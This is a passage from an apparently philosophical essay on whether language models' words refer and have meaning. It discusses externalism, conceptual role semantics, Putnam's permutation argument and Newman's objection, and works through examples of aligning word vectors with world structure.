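Larger models can now predict the output of ordinary programs quite well. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports that a model that simulates a program's execution gave the exact output for 85.0% of the short Python functions in one standard benchmark and 91.4% in another. In the first benchmark, the errors were concentrated in strings of text, which made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers.

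A programmer who understands code should be able to predict what their own program will do. Earlier work found models unreliable at this, but *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) reports that models can do it reliably after training on both writing programs and predicting outputs. Short functions are still an easy case. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) introduces a benchmark of much longer programs, where models must predict both the output and the program's state at two points during execution. It notes that earlier evaluations found models unreliable when a program repeats steps many times.

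A correct prediction may also come largely from familiarity. A function called `reverse` probably reverses something, and a model could guess this from the name without following each line. One way to check is to give a model the rules of an altered language and see whether it follows them. If the rules say that `+` subtracts, then `7+2` should give 5. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) describes a benchmark of how well models adapt to rules they are given, and concludes that they rely on their expectations about code rather than on those rules. Such failures show that a high score on ordinary Python may overstate how closely a model works through the rules. They don't show that the model has no grasp of what `+` normally does, since people also slip when a familiar sign changes its meaning.

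None of this directly tests Bender and Koller's original case. The models in the self-execution study learned from program outputs, which the Java thought experiment excludes. A proper test would require training a model on a large collection of real code, stripped of all unit tests, printed results and comments about what the code does. If that model could predict outputs, even the strict version of the claim about Java would be false.

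## Reference through a language community

A learner that has only text may discover that two expressions stand for the same thing without discovering what the thing is. This matters less if externalism about reference is true. On that view, speakers can often refer to a thing without knowing what it is, because what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as where the speaker got the word and what other people use it for.

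### Names, water and elm trees

Externalism grew out of objections to an older view, which philosophers usually credit to Frege and Russell, that a name refers to whatever fits the description the speaker associates with it. Luke's text saying that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete is a problem for this view. Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article containing that mistake. His only substantive belief about Peano would then be true of Gödel. If the description fixed the reference, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true, but the message is about Peano and is false.

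Examples like this go back to Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980), which explained what a name refers to by the name's history instead of by descriptions. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name, and it spreads from speaker to speaker as if along a chain. Someone at the far end who has heard of Richard Feynman only in passing can refer to him, even if they couldn't tell him from another physicist.

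Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, separates two parts of this account. People first fix a name's reference by pointing to something or describing it, and then they pass the name on. Kripke required that someone who learns a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If you hear "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, you have started a new chain.

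Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words like "water". He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes the same as H₂O. Before modern chemistry, an Earth speaker and her twin would believe the same things about "water". But her word refers to H₂O and her twin's refers to XYZ, because those are the liquids their communities have been using the word for.

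Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points to an elm and says "That's a beech", they are wrong, so their word "beech" must still refer to beeches. Putnam explained this by a division of linguistic labour, in which some people can tell the trees apart and the rest defer to them.

### From Luke to a language model

Mandelkern and Linzen apply these ideas to language models. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

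1. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, although Luke has never met him, couldn't pick him out and has only a false belief about him.
2. So a word can refer to something without the speaker having experience of it, true beliefs of any substance about it, or the ability to recognise it.
3. Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano.
4. A language model learns "Peano" from text that the same community wrote.
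5. So if the model belongs to that community in the relevant sense, its "Peano" refers to Peano too.

The conclusion is conditional because Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that models belong to a language community. They think the right question is whether models belong to one, and that a model's lack of contact with the world doesn't settle it.

This reply to Bender and Koller is unusual because it doesn't dispute that the octopus might be unable to tell from the messages which word goes with coconuts and which with mangoes. The people who sent "coconut" along the cable were talking about coconuts. On an externalist view, that can be enough for the octopus's "coconut" to refer to coconuts, even if the octopus wouldn't recognize one and has no way of finding out what the word refers to.

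It also follows that nobody could discover what a model's words refer to by studying only the model. Suppose the text on Twin Earth matches ours character for character. A model trained on it in the same way would have identical parameters, but its "water" would refer to XYZ. Putnam drew the same conclusion about people, so this need not be an objection.

Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about a person in much the same position as a language model. Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a screen that shows text and sends replies in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would probably say that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. If so, it is possible to refer to things with access only to text. But Izzy also has a human brain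 and wants to get out, which may be why we are confident that his words refer.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that although externalism shows that Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, it doesn't show that Luke could do so without intending to, because a person can intend to refer to something they know nothing about. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some light, implicit intention to use words as others do may be necessary, and they leave open whether models have it.

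### Why water and not oxygen?

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history generally isn't enough to fix its reference, even for people. To explain something, we usually have to show why it happened rather than something else. The history of our word "water" explains why it refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, because H₂O is part of that history and XYZ isn't. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Every time anyone has used the word in front of some water, oxygen has been there too, so the causal history leads back to both.

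Deferring to experts doesn't obviously help, because chemists don't reserve "water" for pure H₂O. They call drinking water "water" like everyone else, and in the laboratory, what they count as water depends on the job. A chemist who needs a warm bath for a reaction will accept ordinary water with its usual mixture of isotopes, but one running an isotope-sensitive experiment may not.

Ostertag is right that a bare causal history doesn't fully explain how a community first fixes what a word refers to. English speakers somehow settled on using "water" for the liquid rather than its ingredients, perhaps because of what they were trying to do with it. But Luke doesn't have to settle this again before he can ask for water, and it isn't clear why a model would have to. Mandelkern and Linzen could therefore accept that a word's reference depends on human purposes as well as causal history, and still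 hold that models inherit that reference.

Shared names are harder to explain this way. A model's training text mentions both Michael Jordan the basketball player and Michael Jordan the computer scientist, who taught at Berkeley. If the model writes "Michael Jordan taught at Berkeley", the sentence is true of the computer scientist but false of the basketball player. The name's history leads back to both men, and the community doesn't settle which one is meant, because each speaker does that on each occasion by having one of them in mind. So something in the model or its conversation has to determine which man the name refers to. Sometimes the user's question does this. Otherwise an internal state of the model would have to, and researchers could look for one.

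Ostertag also argues that naive externalism, which leaves out intentions, isn't Kripke's view, since Kripke made the intention to preserve reference part of the chain. But Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle prevents a model's words from referring if models can have such intentions or if reference doesn't require them.

### A parrot, a printing press and a child

Does a speaker have to intend to use a word as others do, or is it enough to stand in the chain?

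A logician's parrot might learn to say "Peano was Italian". The sound it makes traces back through the logician's use of the name to Peano, but the parrot isn't telling anyone about him. So being part of such a chain isn't enough to make someone a member of the language community.

A printing press has even less claim to belong to a language community, but when it prints a biography of Peano, his name refers to him in every copy. So a word can refer to something even if whatever produced it doesn't. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between what a word refers to and what a speaker refers to in using it. The words in the parrot's sentence may refer in the same way as words on a printed page or in a recording of the logician's voice.

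A two-year-old who says "Nana's in Leeds" refers to Leeds even though she has no idea what a city is, let alone what reference or a speech community is. Mandelkern and Linzen use the example of children to warn against setting a higher standard for models than for people. Whatever intention the child has can't involve thinking about how words work. But she does more than the parrot, because she can put "Leeds" into sentences she hasn't heard, ask whether Leeds is far away, and change what she says when someone tells her that Nana has gone home.

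Language models can do these things too. Mandelkern and Linzen consider the suggestion that belonging to a language community requires drawing the inferences that other members draw, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". They see no special difficulty for models here, because models are better placed to learn connections between words than anything else. If ability with a word is what separates the child from the parrot, current models are like the child in this respect.

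If an intention separates them, the answer is less clear. Koch assumes that models have no intentions and argues that they can refer without them. In his view, a person needs the intention to preserve a name's reference only when learning the name. Later uses keep that reference unless the person intends something different. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, his reply to a critic, Koch explains that Kripke's condition is meant to rule out cases like the aardvark. People are free to abandon a practice of using a name, so their intentions matter. Developers build a model to continue the practices in its training text, so the model's design can take the place of intention.

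This is a plausible account of why "Peano" in a model's output isn't a new name that happens to look like the old one. But a printing press also preserves names by design, so Koch's argument doesn't show that the model is more of a participant than the press. Models can also depart from the practices in their training text. If a user says "My aardvark is called Napoleon. What should he eat?", a good chatbot will use "Napoleon" for the aardvark. It then continues the user's practice, so the model's design alone doesn't determine which practice a given "Napoleon" continues.

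Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, offers a simpler route to reference. Someone who doesn't know Swahili can say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing which word is the noun and which is the verb, and "mbwa" still refers to dogs. Dust that settled into the shape of that sentence would contain no words. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings. Koch answers that producing a word also depends on intention. If a person coughs and the noise happens to sound like "go", they haven't said "go", however good their grammar is. But a cough doesn't come from the person's knowledge of grammar, so it isn't a clear counterexample to Green.

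### Do words refer, or only people?

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object to externalism itself. They point out that the standard examples are all names and words for natural kinds. It is much less clear what the history of a word like "democracy" or "love" would lead back to, if not concepts in people's minds. What "here" and "us" refer to depends on who is speaking and where, and a chatbot has no clear location.

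They conclude that externalism applies to only a narrow class of expressions. That seems right, but the class includes "Peano", "coconut" and many of the other words that matter in the grounding dispute.

Their deeper objection is that meaning is internal to minds. On this view, a word is something like an instruction to the brain's systems for thinking and planning, and two people can communicate because their internal languages overlap enough. It is people who refer to things, not words, and they do so using their intentions and their internal picture of the world. Baggio and Murphy say that the ants' track and Luke's message give a reader the same data, and that the difference lies in the reader, who suspects an intention behind one and not the other.

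They add that we can't be sure a virus didn't produce the message on our phone. But this seems to count against their argument, because if we can wrongly believe that Luke wrote the message, then where it came from doesn't depend on what we believe.

Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model trained only on ant tracks that happen to spell out English sentences. They think such a model would obviously have no philosophical significance, however fluent it became. Externalists can agree that its words wouldn't refer, since nobody had used the tracks to talk about anything. They would add that a model trained on Wikipedia is different because of the history of its text.

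Baggio and Murphy want to keep the idea that a model's output can be false. If a model writes "Peano taught in Bologna", they want to be able to call this wrong (he taught in Turin), and not just wrong on some reader's interpretation. They propose that the output is *about* Peano, in the sense that it has the same subject matter as a person's sentence would, although the model doesn't refer to him. This is close to what an externalist might say about the printing press. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether anything the model itself does counts as referring.

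### Libraries and new names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written and have no ideas of their own. Lederman and Mahowald develop this view, which they call bibliotechnism, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). They say an author's words have basic meaning, which they define as meaning that only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. Copies of those words have derivative meaning, even if nobody intended to make the copy, as when a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier.

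Models write sentences that nobody has written before, so they can't be simple copiers. Lederman and Mahowald show that new sentences can still have derivative meaning. For example, a program that replaces every name in a sentence with another name from its data might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program took each word from someone who meant it and kept the structure that made the original intelligible. A program that draws words at random might produce the Shakespeare sentence by luck, but Lederman and Mahowald judge that the sentence would then mean no more than marks the wind made in sand.

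A language model is more like the name-swapping program. It reliably produces intelligible text from intelligible data, and it would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that its sentences have meaning even if it has no mind.

A new name for a new thing is more difficult to explain. Suppose we ask a model to draw something from keyboard characters, invent names for its parts and describe it. It draws this:

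```
     *
    / \
   |   |
   |___|~~~~
```

It then writes: "I'll call the star the quib and the wavy line the dorrel. The dorrel starts at the bottom right corner, well below the quib." The description is correct, and it would be incorrect if the model had drawn the dorrel above the quib. So "dorrel" seems to refer to the wavy line. But no author ever used the word for that line, which didn't exist until the model drew it, so it is unclear whose usage could give the name its meaning.

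Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people:

- The people who rated the model's answers in post-training. But models without this training could probably do the task well enough too.
- The model's makers. A thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has thought of, because its maker intended the numbers to stand for temperatures. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* similarly derives the meaning of a model's output from the intentions behind its design. But one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build an identical one just to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's "dorrel" meant anything.
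- The user, who asked for the names. But a program could produce the same request by chance, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.
- The reader. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but readers can make equally good sense of a sentence that the wind wrote.

A defender of the library view could also reply that the new name gets its reference from old words. Kripke allowed that a description can fix a name's reference, and the model supplied one, "the wavy line", whose words already have derivative meaning. The name-swapping program may answer the objection that only an agent can decide what a name will stand for. Suppose the program prints "Let's call the longest river in Africa Blop. Blop flows north." If the second sentence strikes us as true, a new name can refer without the program intending anything.

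This reply works less well for Lederman and Mahowald's other example. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name and give true facts about the person without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take this to be Robespierre, but Saint-Just also sat on the Committee and died on the same day, so the description fits both men. If the name refers to Robespierre in particular, this is probably because GPT-4 had picked him.

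Researchers could check this by restarting the conversation many times from the same point and asking which town Marion Starlight came from. If the answers sometimes fit Robespierre and sometimes Saint-Just, the model may never have selected one of them. If the answers always fit Robespierre, they could look for an internal state that represents him and see whether changing it changes the answers.

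Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation of such cases is that the model intends the name to stand for something. Interpretationists credit a system with intentions when doing so explains its behaviour well, so for them this is evidence that the model has intentions. Lederman and Mahowald claim no more than this, and they say much more work is needed to show how reliably models perform such tasks.

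### Norms of use

In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Gubelmann (2024) rejects the idea that words get their meaning by being connected to things. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, Gubelmann holds that meaning lies in the norms for using sentences. If you say "This ball is red", other people can hold you to "This ball is not white all over". They can't do that if you say "This ball is old", and differences like this distinguish the meanings of "red" and "old".

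People who follow these norms leave patterns in their writing, and a model can learn the norms from those patterns. On this account, no connection between words and things is missing, so the symbol grounding problem doesn't arise.

But some norms connect words to things. English speakers should say "That's a dog" when they point at a dog, not at a cat. Gubelmann acknowledges that Brandom's theory needs an account of such observations. A text-only model can learn what people write about pointing at dogs, but it never has to apply the rule to a dog. So part of the grounding problem remains, as a question about how much of our practice with a word appears in text.

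Gubelmann also argues that a neural network contains no symbols that need grounding. The usual reason for thinking that human minds use internal symbols is that people can reason systematically, and in 2024 Gubelmann saw no solid evidence that models could. Models have since made enough progress on hard mathematics that this view is difficult to maintain. Their progress doesn't prove that they contain symbols, but Gubelmann had said that new reasons to posit symbols would reopen the question.

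The most serious difficulty concerns accountability. A norm applies to people whom others can hold to it. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea discusses a lawyer who cited a case in a brief, *Matter of Bourguignon*, that a language model had made up. The lawyer had to answer for this because she had claimed that the case existed and her profession required her to check, while the model had no professional standing to lose.

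In slides from May 2024, Gubelmann argues that a model acts in accordance with the norms of language but doesn't follow them, because following a norm requires being able to decide to break it, for instance by lying. Gubelmann concludes that models don't understand meaning, even though nothing in principle limits what they can do with language. On this view, the sentence "This is a dog" can still have its ordinary meaning when a model prints it, because that meaning comes from the norms of the language community, even though the model isn't a party to them.

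Whether models can break norms in this sense is partly an empirical question. If researchers found that a model represented a claim as false and wrote it anyway because this would get the user to do something, that would be very close to deciding to lie. The finding would still leave out the social side of accountability, which depends on how people treat the model as well as on what happens inside it.

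## Meaning as a place in a network of relations

Gubelmann's norms govern what people may say to one another. Conceptual role semantics is a similar theory about what happens inside a single thinker, in which a concept gets its meaning from how the thinker uses it. In his dictionary argument, Harnad assumed that links to other symbols can give a symbol meaning only if some of those symbols already have meaning. Conceptual role semantics rejects this assumption because it allows a whole network of concepts to acquire meaning together.

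### Conceptual role and inferential role

Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, defines the meaning of a representation as its role in the thinker's perception, thought and decisions, including the effects it would have had in other circumstances. Students of Newtonian mechanics, for example, learn "force", "mass", "momentum" and related terms together by solving problems with them, rather than from definitions of each term that avoid the others. The theory also works well for "and". Someone has this concept if they readily infer "It's cold and it's dark" from "It's cold" and "It's dark", and infer either half from the whole.

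Inferential role is the part of a concept's role that consists of steps from one thought to another. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, someone with the concept *vixen* is prepared to infer that a female fox is a vixen and that a vixen is a mammal. A text-only model could make both inferences. Broader versions of the theory also count seeing a fox and thinking "vixen" as part of the concept's role, which a text-only model couldn't do.

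Gilbert Harman, in a paper in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, defends a broad version in which roles include relations to things in the world. On his view, the concept *green* depends partly on perception and partly on inferences, such as that a green fruit may be unripe. Block also describes a two-factor version, in which roles stop at the body's surface and a separate theory explains reference. This version can account for Twin Earth, where the same roles go with different liquids. So neither version implies that text alone is enough for reference.

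Both versions need a way to determine which of a concept's relations count towards its meaning. A language model may have learned to predict "he" after "The professor said that", but we wouldn't want to conclude that its word "professor" partly means "male". If every relation counted, no two people would mean quite the same thing by any word, because no two people share all their beliefs. Block suggests that similar roles may be enough. Mistakes are harder to deal with. In an example Block takes from Kripke, someone says that 57 + 65 = 5. They may have made an error in addition, or they may be correctly applying some other rule that they call "+". The role they actually give the sign includes this step either way, so it doesn't settle which they are doing.

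### Postage stamps and perpetual motion machines

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use conceptual role to answer Bender and Koller. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although nobody can point to what they refer to.
2. Even a word for ordinary objects, such as "postage stamp", could apply to countless things that nobody has thought of yet.
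3. So reference isn't what gives words their meaning in general.
4. A concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, such as the relations of *postage stamp* to *payment*, *letter* and *delivery*.
5. People's concepts shape what they write, so text contains evidence of these relations.
6. Models trained on text develop internal states that relate to one another in partly the same way.
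7. So these models already have some of the meaning that people's words have.

Piantadosi and Hill support the second premise by imagining stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house and pheromone stamps for intelligent ants. These examples show that no list of visible features defines a stamp. They are weaker evidence against reference itself, because externalists don't require anyone to have thought of every stamp in advance. "Perpetual motion machine" may also inherit its meaning from "motion" and "machine", as "zebra" does from "horse" and "stripes" in Harnad's account, but "justice" is harder to explain this way.

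To support the fifth premise, they compare a language model to someone who works out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon. They also cite a result showing that, in a physical system with several changing quantities, a record of just one of them over time can sometimes reveal the geometry of the whole system's behaviour. This is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about how little text can reveal. But the reconstruction gives the shape of the behaviour, and someone who didn't know where the measurements came from might not be able to tell what kind of system produced them.

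Piantadosi and Hill treat the sixth premise as an empirical claim. Whether it is true depends on how a model's internal states relate to one another, so the fact that the training data contain only text doesn't settle it. They also think meaning comes in degrees. "Water" meant something before anyone knew it was H₂O, and the discovery enriched the concept. Likewise, the octopus lacks the part of the concept *coconut* that concerns how coconuts look, but it may have other parts.

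They also claim that having the right relations lets a person determine what a word refers to. This is much stronger than saying that relations are part of meaning.

### What do vectors add to symbols?

In a language model, the vector for "cat" is closer to the vector for "dog" than to the vector for "cap". This affects what the model does, because a network tends to treat nearby vectors alike. In a symbolic program, the word "cat" looks more like "cap" than like "dog", but this resemblance doesn't affect what the program does. Piantadosi and Hill cite research that recovered scales from word vectors, such as one from "safe" to "dangerous". So the geometry of the vectors stores part of each word's conceptual role, including differences of degree that a symbolic program would need separate rules for.

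The individual numbers are still arbitrary. Suppose "cat" is (1, 0) and "dog" is (0.8, 0.6), which gives a dot product of 0.8. If we rotate the whole space by 90 degrees, the vectors become (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the dot product is still 0.8. If we also adjust the network's parameters to match, its output stays the same. Only the pattern of relations matters, and that pattern reflects how people use the words.

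The complaint that a representation's form has nothing to do with its meaning therefore doesn't apply to vectors. But vectors don't explain what ties the whole pattern to cats and dogs rather than to other things arranged in the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe this problem as being trapped in a "carousel of numbers".

### Swapping a bear and a coconut

Hilary Putnam's permutation argument shows how serious this problem is. Suppose the octopus's world contains only four things: A, B, a bear and a coconut. A and B fear the bear. A and the bear eat the coconut, but B doesn't. Four names and two verbs make 32 simple sentences, such as "B eats the coconut". Four of them are true and 28 are false.

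Now let "the bear" refer to the coconut and "the coconut" refer to the bear. This change alone would make "A fears the bear" false, since A isn't afraid of the coconut. So we change the verbs too, by swapping the bear and the coconut in the list of pairs that each verb applies to:

| Word | Usual interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | A | A |
| "B" | B | B |
| "the bear" | the bear | the coconut |
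| "the coconut" | the coconut | the bear |
| "fears" | (A, bear), (B, bear) | (A, coconut), (B, coconut) |
| "eats" | (A, coconut), (bear, coconut) | (A, bear), (coconut, bear) |

"The bear eats the coconut" is still true, because the new list for "eats" includes the pair (coconut, bear). "B eats the coconut" is still false, because the list doesn't include (B, bear). All 32 sentences keep their truth values, and so do longer ones built from them. The same thing happens with any number of objects. If π is the swap, *a* and *b* are the things two names usually refer to, and *R* is the set of pairs a verb usually applies to, then

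$$(a, b) \in R \iff (\pi(a), \pi(b)) \in \pi(R)$$

where π(*R*) is the set of swapped pairs. The philosopher Williams (2008), in *The price of inscrutability*, puts this by saying that the twists in the names and the twists in the predicates "cancel out". Williams also proves a version for much richer languages, in which the swap preserves whatever a theory of meaning assigns to whole sentences, and not just their truth values.

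So even a complete list of the true sentences wouldn't rule out the swap. Neither would the relations among a model's vectors, since the swap doesn't change them. Relations within the network, even if they are all correct, don't by themselves determine what the words refer to.

Putnam's argument was about people's words, though, and our own true sentences also stay true under the same swap. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, finds it incredible that our words could refer so loosely, and concludes that something besides the truth of our sentences must limit what our words refer to. Anyone who uses the permutation argument against language models needs to explain what sets this limit and why models lack it.

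### Newman's objection to Russell

As Lewis notes, the mathematician M. H. A. Newman had anticipated the argument half a century earlier. Bertrand Russell had claimed that we know only the structure of the parts of the world we don't perceive. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, illustrated this with a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots for any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, though its dots and lines needn't resemble people or acquaintance.

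Newman objected that it is almost empty to say that the world has a certain structure under *some* relation. Suppose we match any four things, such as a spoon, the Moon, an umbrella and Luke, in that order to A, B, the bear and the coconut. Let "fears" apply to the pairs (spoon, umbrella) and (Moon, umbrella), and let "eats" apply to (spoon, Luke) and (umbrella, Luke). The 32 sentences then have the same truth values as before. So if we know only that four things have this structure under some two relations, we know only how many things there are. Unlike Putnam's swap, Newman's version replaces the objects, but both depend on counting any set of pairs as a relation.

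A claim about structure is much more informative when it specifies the relation in advance. The claim that acquaintance links four particular people in a ring, for example, could easily be false. A match between a model's colour vectors and people's judgements of similarity is likewise not trivial, because researchers choose the judgements before they look for the match. Lutz (2017) points out in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* that knowing a structure whose relation is specified is real knowledge, although it leaves open which objects are in the structure.

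### What could rule out the swap?

Lewis proposes that some relations and classes are more natural than others, and that words refer to the natural ones where possible. The pairs related by fearing share a real similarity. The swapped version of "fears" relates A and B to a coconut only because they fear something else.

Newman had considered a similar proposal and thought that if we knew only which things relations held between, we couldn't separate the important relations from the trivial ones. Lewis would answer that the difference is in the world, whether or not we can detect it. Putnam's general reply to such proposals is that a theory about natural relations is just more theory, and a swap can reinterpret the word "natural" too. Lewis responds that an interpretation has to satisfy the constraint itself, not merely make a sentence about it true. This seems right. A locked door keeps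 people out whatever anyone takes the word "locked" to mean. Externalists can respond in the same way that people's past dealings with coconuts rule out the swap.

Lewis's proposal would help language models as much as people, because naturalness belongs to the things referred to and doesn't depend on the speaker's causal contact with them. But researchers can't test it, since a model would behave the same way under either interpretation. Naturalness alone also can't determine whether a word refers to coconuts or mangoes, because both are natural kinds.

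A second possibility is that a rich structure fits the world in very few ways. In the example, we can count the interpretations that give all 32 sentences their correct truth values, assuming that each name refers to a different one of the four things:

| What we know in advance | Interpretations that fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 24 |
| What "A" and "B" refer to | 2 |
| What "fears" stands for | 2 |
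| What "fears" stands for and what "A" refers to | 1 |
| That the verbs stand for fearing and eating, in some order | 1 |

The last row shows that a short list of permitted relations can be enough to work out what each name refers to and which verb is which. The pattern is so asymmetrical that only one assignment fits. If it were more symmetrical, several would fit.

If this reply is right and the relations among our concepts are lopsided enough, researchers should be able to match a model's vectors to an independently measured structure without labelled pairs, and other ways of matching them should fit clearly worse. Piantadosi and Hill cite a related success, in which a program learned to translate by aligning word vectors from two languages without being given any translations. But the program matched text to text, so its success doesn't show that either language's vectors would match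 the world.

The table also shows that a few fixed points help only in combination with limits on the relations. Knowing what "A" and "B" refer to doesn't rule out the swap, because the swap doesn't change what they refer to. If we know that "fears" stands for fearing, A and B can still change places, but learning who A is then settles everything. Newman reached a similar conclusion, that we must know at least one relation directly. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* argues that Newman's objection need not defeat Russell's theory, because Russell already held that we perceive some relations.

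If a model's word vectors have the right structure, a few labelled examples should greatly improve its guesses about the rest, whereas a model without that structure would need a label for nearly every word. Louwerse found a small effect of this kind in an experiment with positive and negative words. Such an improvement would show that the vectors' structure makes them easy to connect to the world, but not that they were connected before anyone supplied the labels.

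The remaining option is to deny that meaning requires reference. The swap is then harmless because it leaves every conceptual role unchanged. This works for "and", and perhaps for "justice". But whether "A fears the bear" is true depends on a bear, and a theory based only on relations among concepts can't explain why. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inferential theories need some link to the world, as when someone says "This is a cat" on seeing one. Piantadosi and Hill also accept that reference matters for some concepts, as one optional part of a concept's role, so the permutation argument still needs an answer for those concepts.

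Their theory predicts that a model whose internal relations resemble a person's will draw similar inferences, even about glass stamps, and that changing those relations will change the inferences. Researchers can test both predictions, but they can't settle by experiment whether to call the result "meaning" if reference is missing.

### Referential profiles

The physicist Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, combines relations within the network with the history of the text. Rhee thinks philosophers put too much weight on single links between words and things. People refer to Paris through what Rhee calls a referential profile, an organised set of abilities to describe the city, tell it apart from other places, draw inferences about it and correct mistakes. People remember Paris and think about it differently, but their profiles converge on the same city.

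These practices leave relational traces in text. People write about Paris in connection with France, the Louvre and the Olympics, and they write differently about Paris, Texas. Rhee describes a chain from the world to what people do, then to their language, the training data and finally the model's parameters.

The mathematics of next-token prediction shows how the last step can work. Let $z_v$ be the model's score for the word *v*, $p(v)$ the probability it gives to *v*, and *L* the training penalty. Then

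$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - y_v$$

where $y_v$ is 1 for the word that actually comes next and 0 for every other word. Suppose that after "Paris is the capital of" a model gives "France" a probability of 0.7 and "Texas" 0.1. The formula gives −0.3 for "France" and 0.1 for "Texas", so training pushes the first score up and the second down. Each prediction adjusts the competition among all the words in the vocabulary. Over many sentences, these adjustments make the model sensitive to which Paris the context is about.

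This could help with the name "Michael Jordan", whose history doesn't settle whether a model means the basketball player or the computer scientist, because the context could activate the profile of one or the other. Rhee also suggests that models often produce false statements because they activate the wrong profile. If so, a model that confuses the two men should show signs of the wrong profile in its activations before it writes the false sentence, and replacing that profile should correct the mistake.

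Rhee's main evidence comes from interventions. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model's output turned towards the bridge. Other researchers found neurons in BERT that contribute to its answers about particular facts, such as which country Paris is the capital of, however the question is worded. These findings show that models use internal states that bring together much of what people write about a thing. But amplifying a "coconut" feature in the octopus would have the same effect on its messages whether the feature was about coconuts or bears.

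Rhee accepts that relations between words alone can't provide reference, and claims only that models may have a derivative form of it, inherited from people. The history of the text therefore has to rule out the swap. It also explains why the profile carries information about Paris, as smoke does about fire. The numerical structure explains how a model can use what it inherits. To call a profile "wrong", as Rhee does in explaining false statements, we also need a standard for which profile the model should have activated.

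## Do vectors learned from text match the structure of the world?

The relations among a model's vectors alone can't determine what its words refer to, because swapping the bear and the coconut leaves every relation unchanged. But researchers can measure how closely those relations match relations in the world. A good match would mean that text carries much of the world's structure. A learner that had picked up that structure might need only a little outside help to connect its words to things.

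### Comparing two structures

Suppose a model has read a great deal about a village, and we want to know whether its vectors for four buildings match the map. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but these invented ones have two:

| Building | Position (km east, km north) | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| School | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Church | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Mill | (3, 4) | (−4, 2) |
| Pub | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

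Representational similarity analysis ignores the coordinates and compares only the distances between items:

| Pair | Distance on the map | Distance between vectors |
|---|---|---|
| School and pub | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| School and church | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Church and pub | 3.16 | 2.24 |
| Church and mill | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Mill and pub | 4.24 | 3.61 |
| School and mill | 5.00 | 4.47 |

The two columns put the pairs in nearly the same order. Kendall's τ, a common measure of this similarity, compares every two rows to see whether the same row has the longer distance in both columns. It does in 14 of the 15 comparisons here and doesn't in the other one, so τ is (14 − 1)/15, or about 0.87. A score of 1 means the order is identical.

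Linear alignment instead looks for a matrix *W* that turns each vector $x_i$ into the matching position $y_i$ with as little error as possible:

$$\min_W \sum_i \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

In the village, this matrix does it perfectly:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.5 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

*W* turns the mill's vector (−4, 2), for example, into (3, 4). Because *W* can stretch the space as well as rotate it, linear alignment can correct distortions that lower the score in representational similarity analysis. But if each vector had hundreds of numbers, some *W* would almost always fit four buildings to any positions we chose, so a good fit would be little evidence that the vectors matched the real layout. Researchers therefore fit *W* on some items and test it on others. Here the church and the mill are enough to work out *W*, which then puts the pub in the right place.

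Both methods also need a chance baseline, the score to expect if the two structures are unrelated. Researchers usually get one by shuffling which vector belongs to which item. There are 24 ways to assign the four vectors to the four buildings, and the average τ across them is 0. But wrongly swapping the church and the pub also gives a score of 0.87. A score that high would therefore come up by chance in two shuffles out of 24, so four buildings are too few to show much.

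### Colour words

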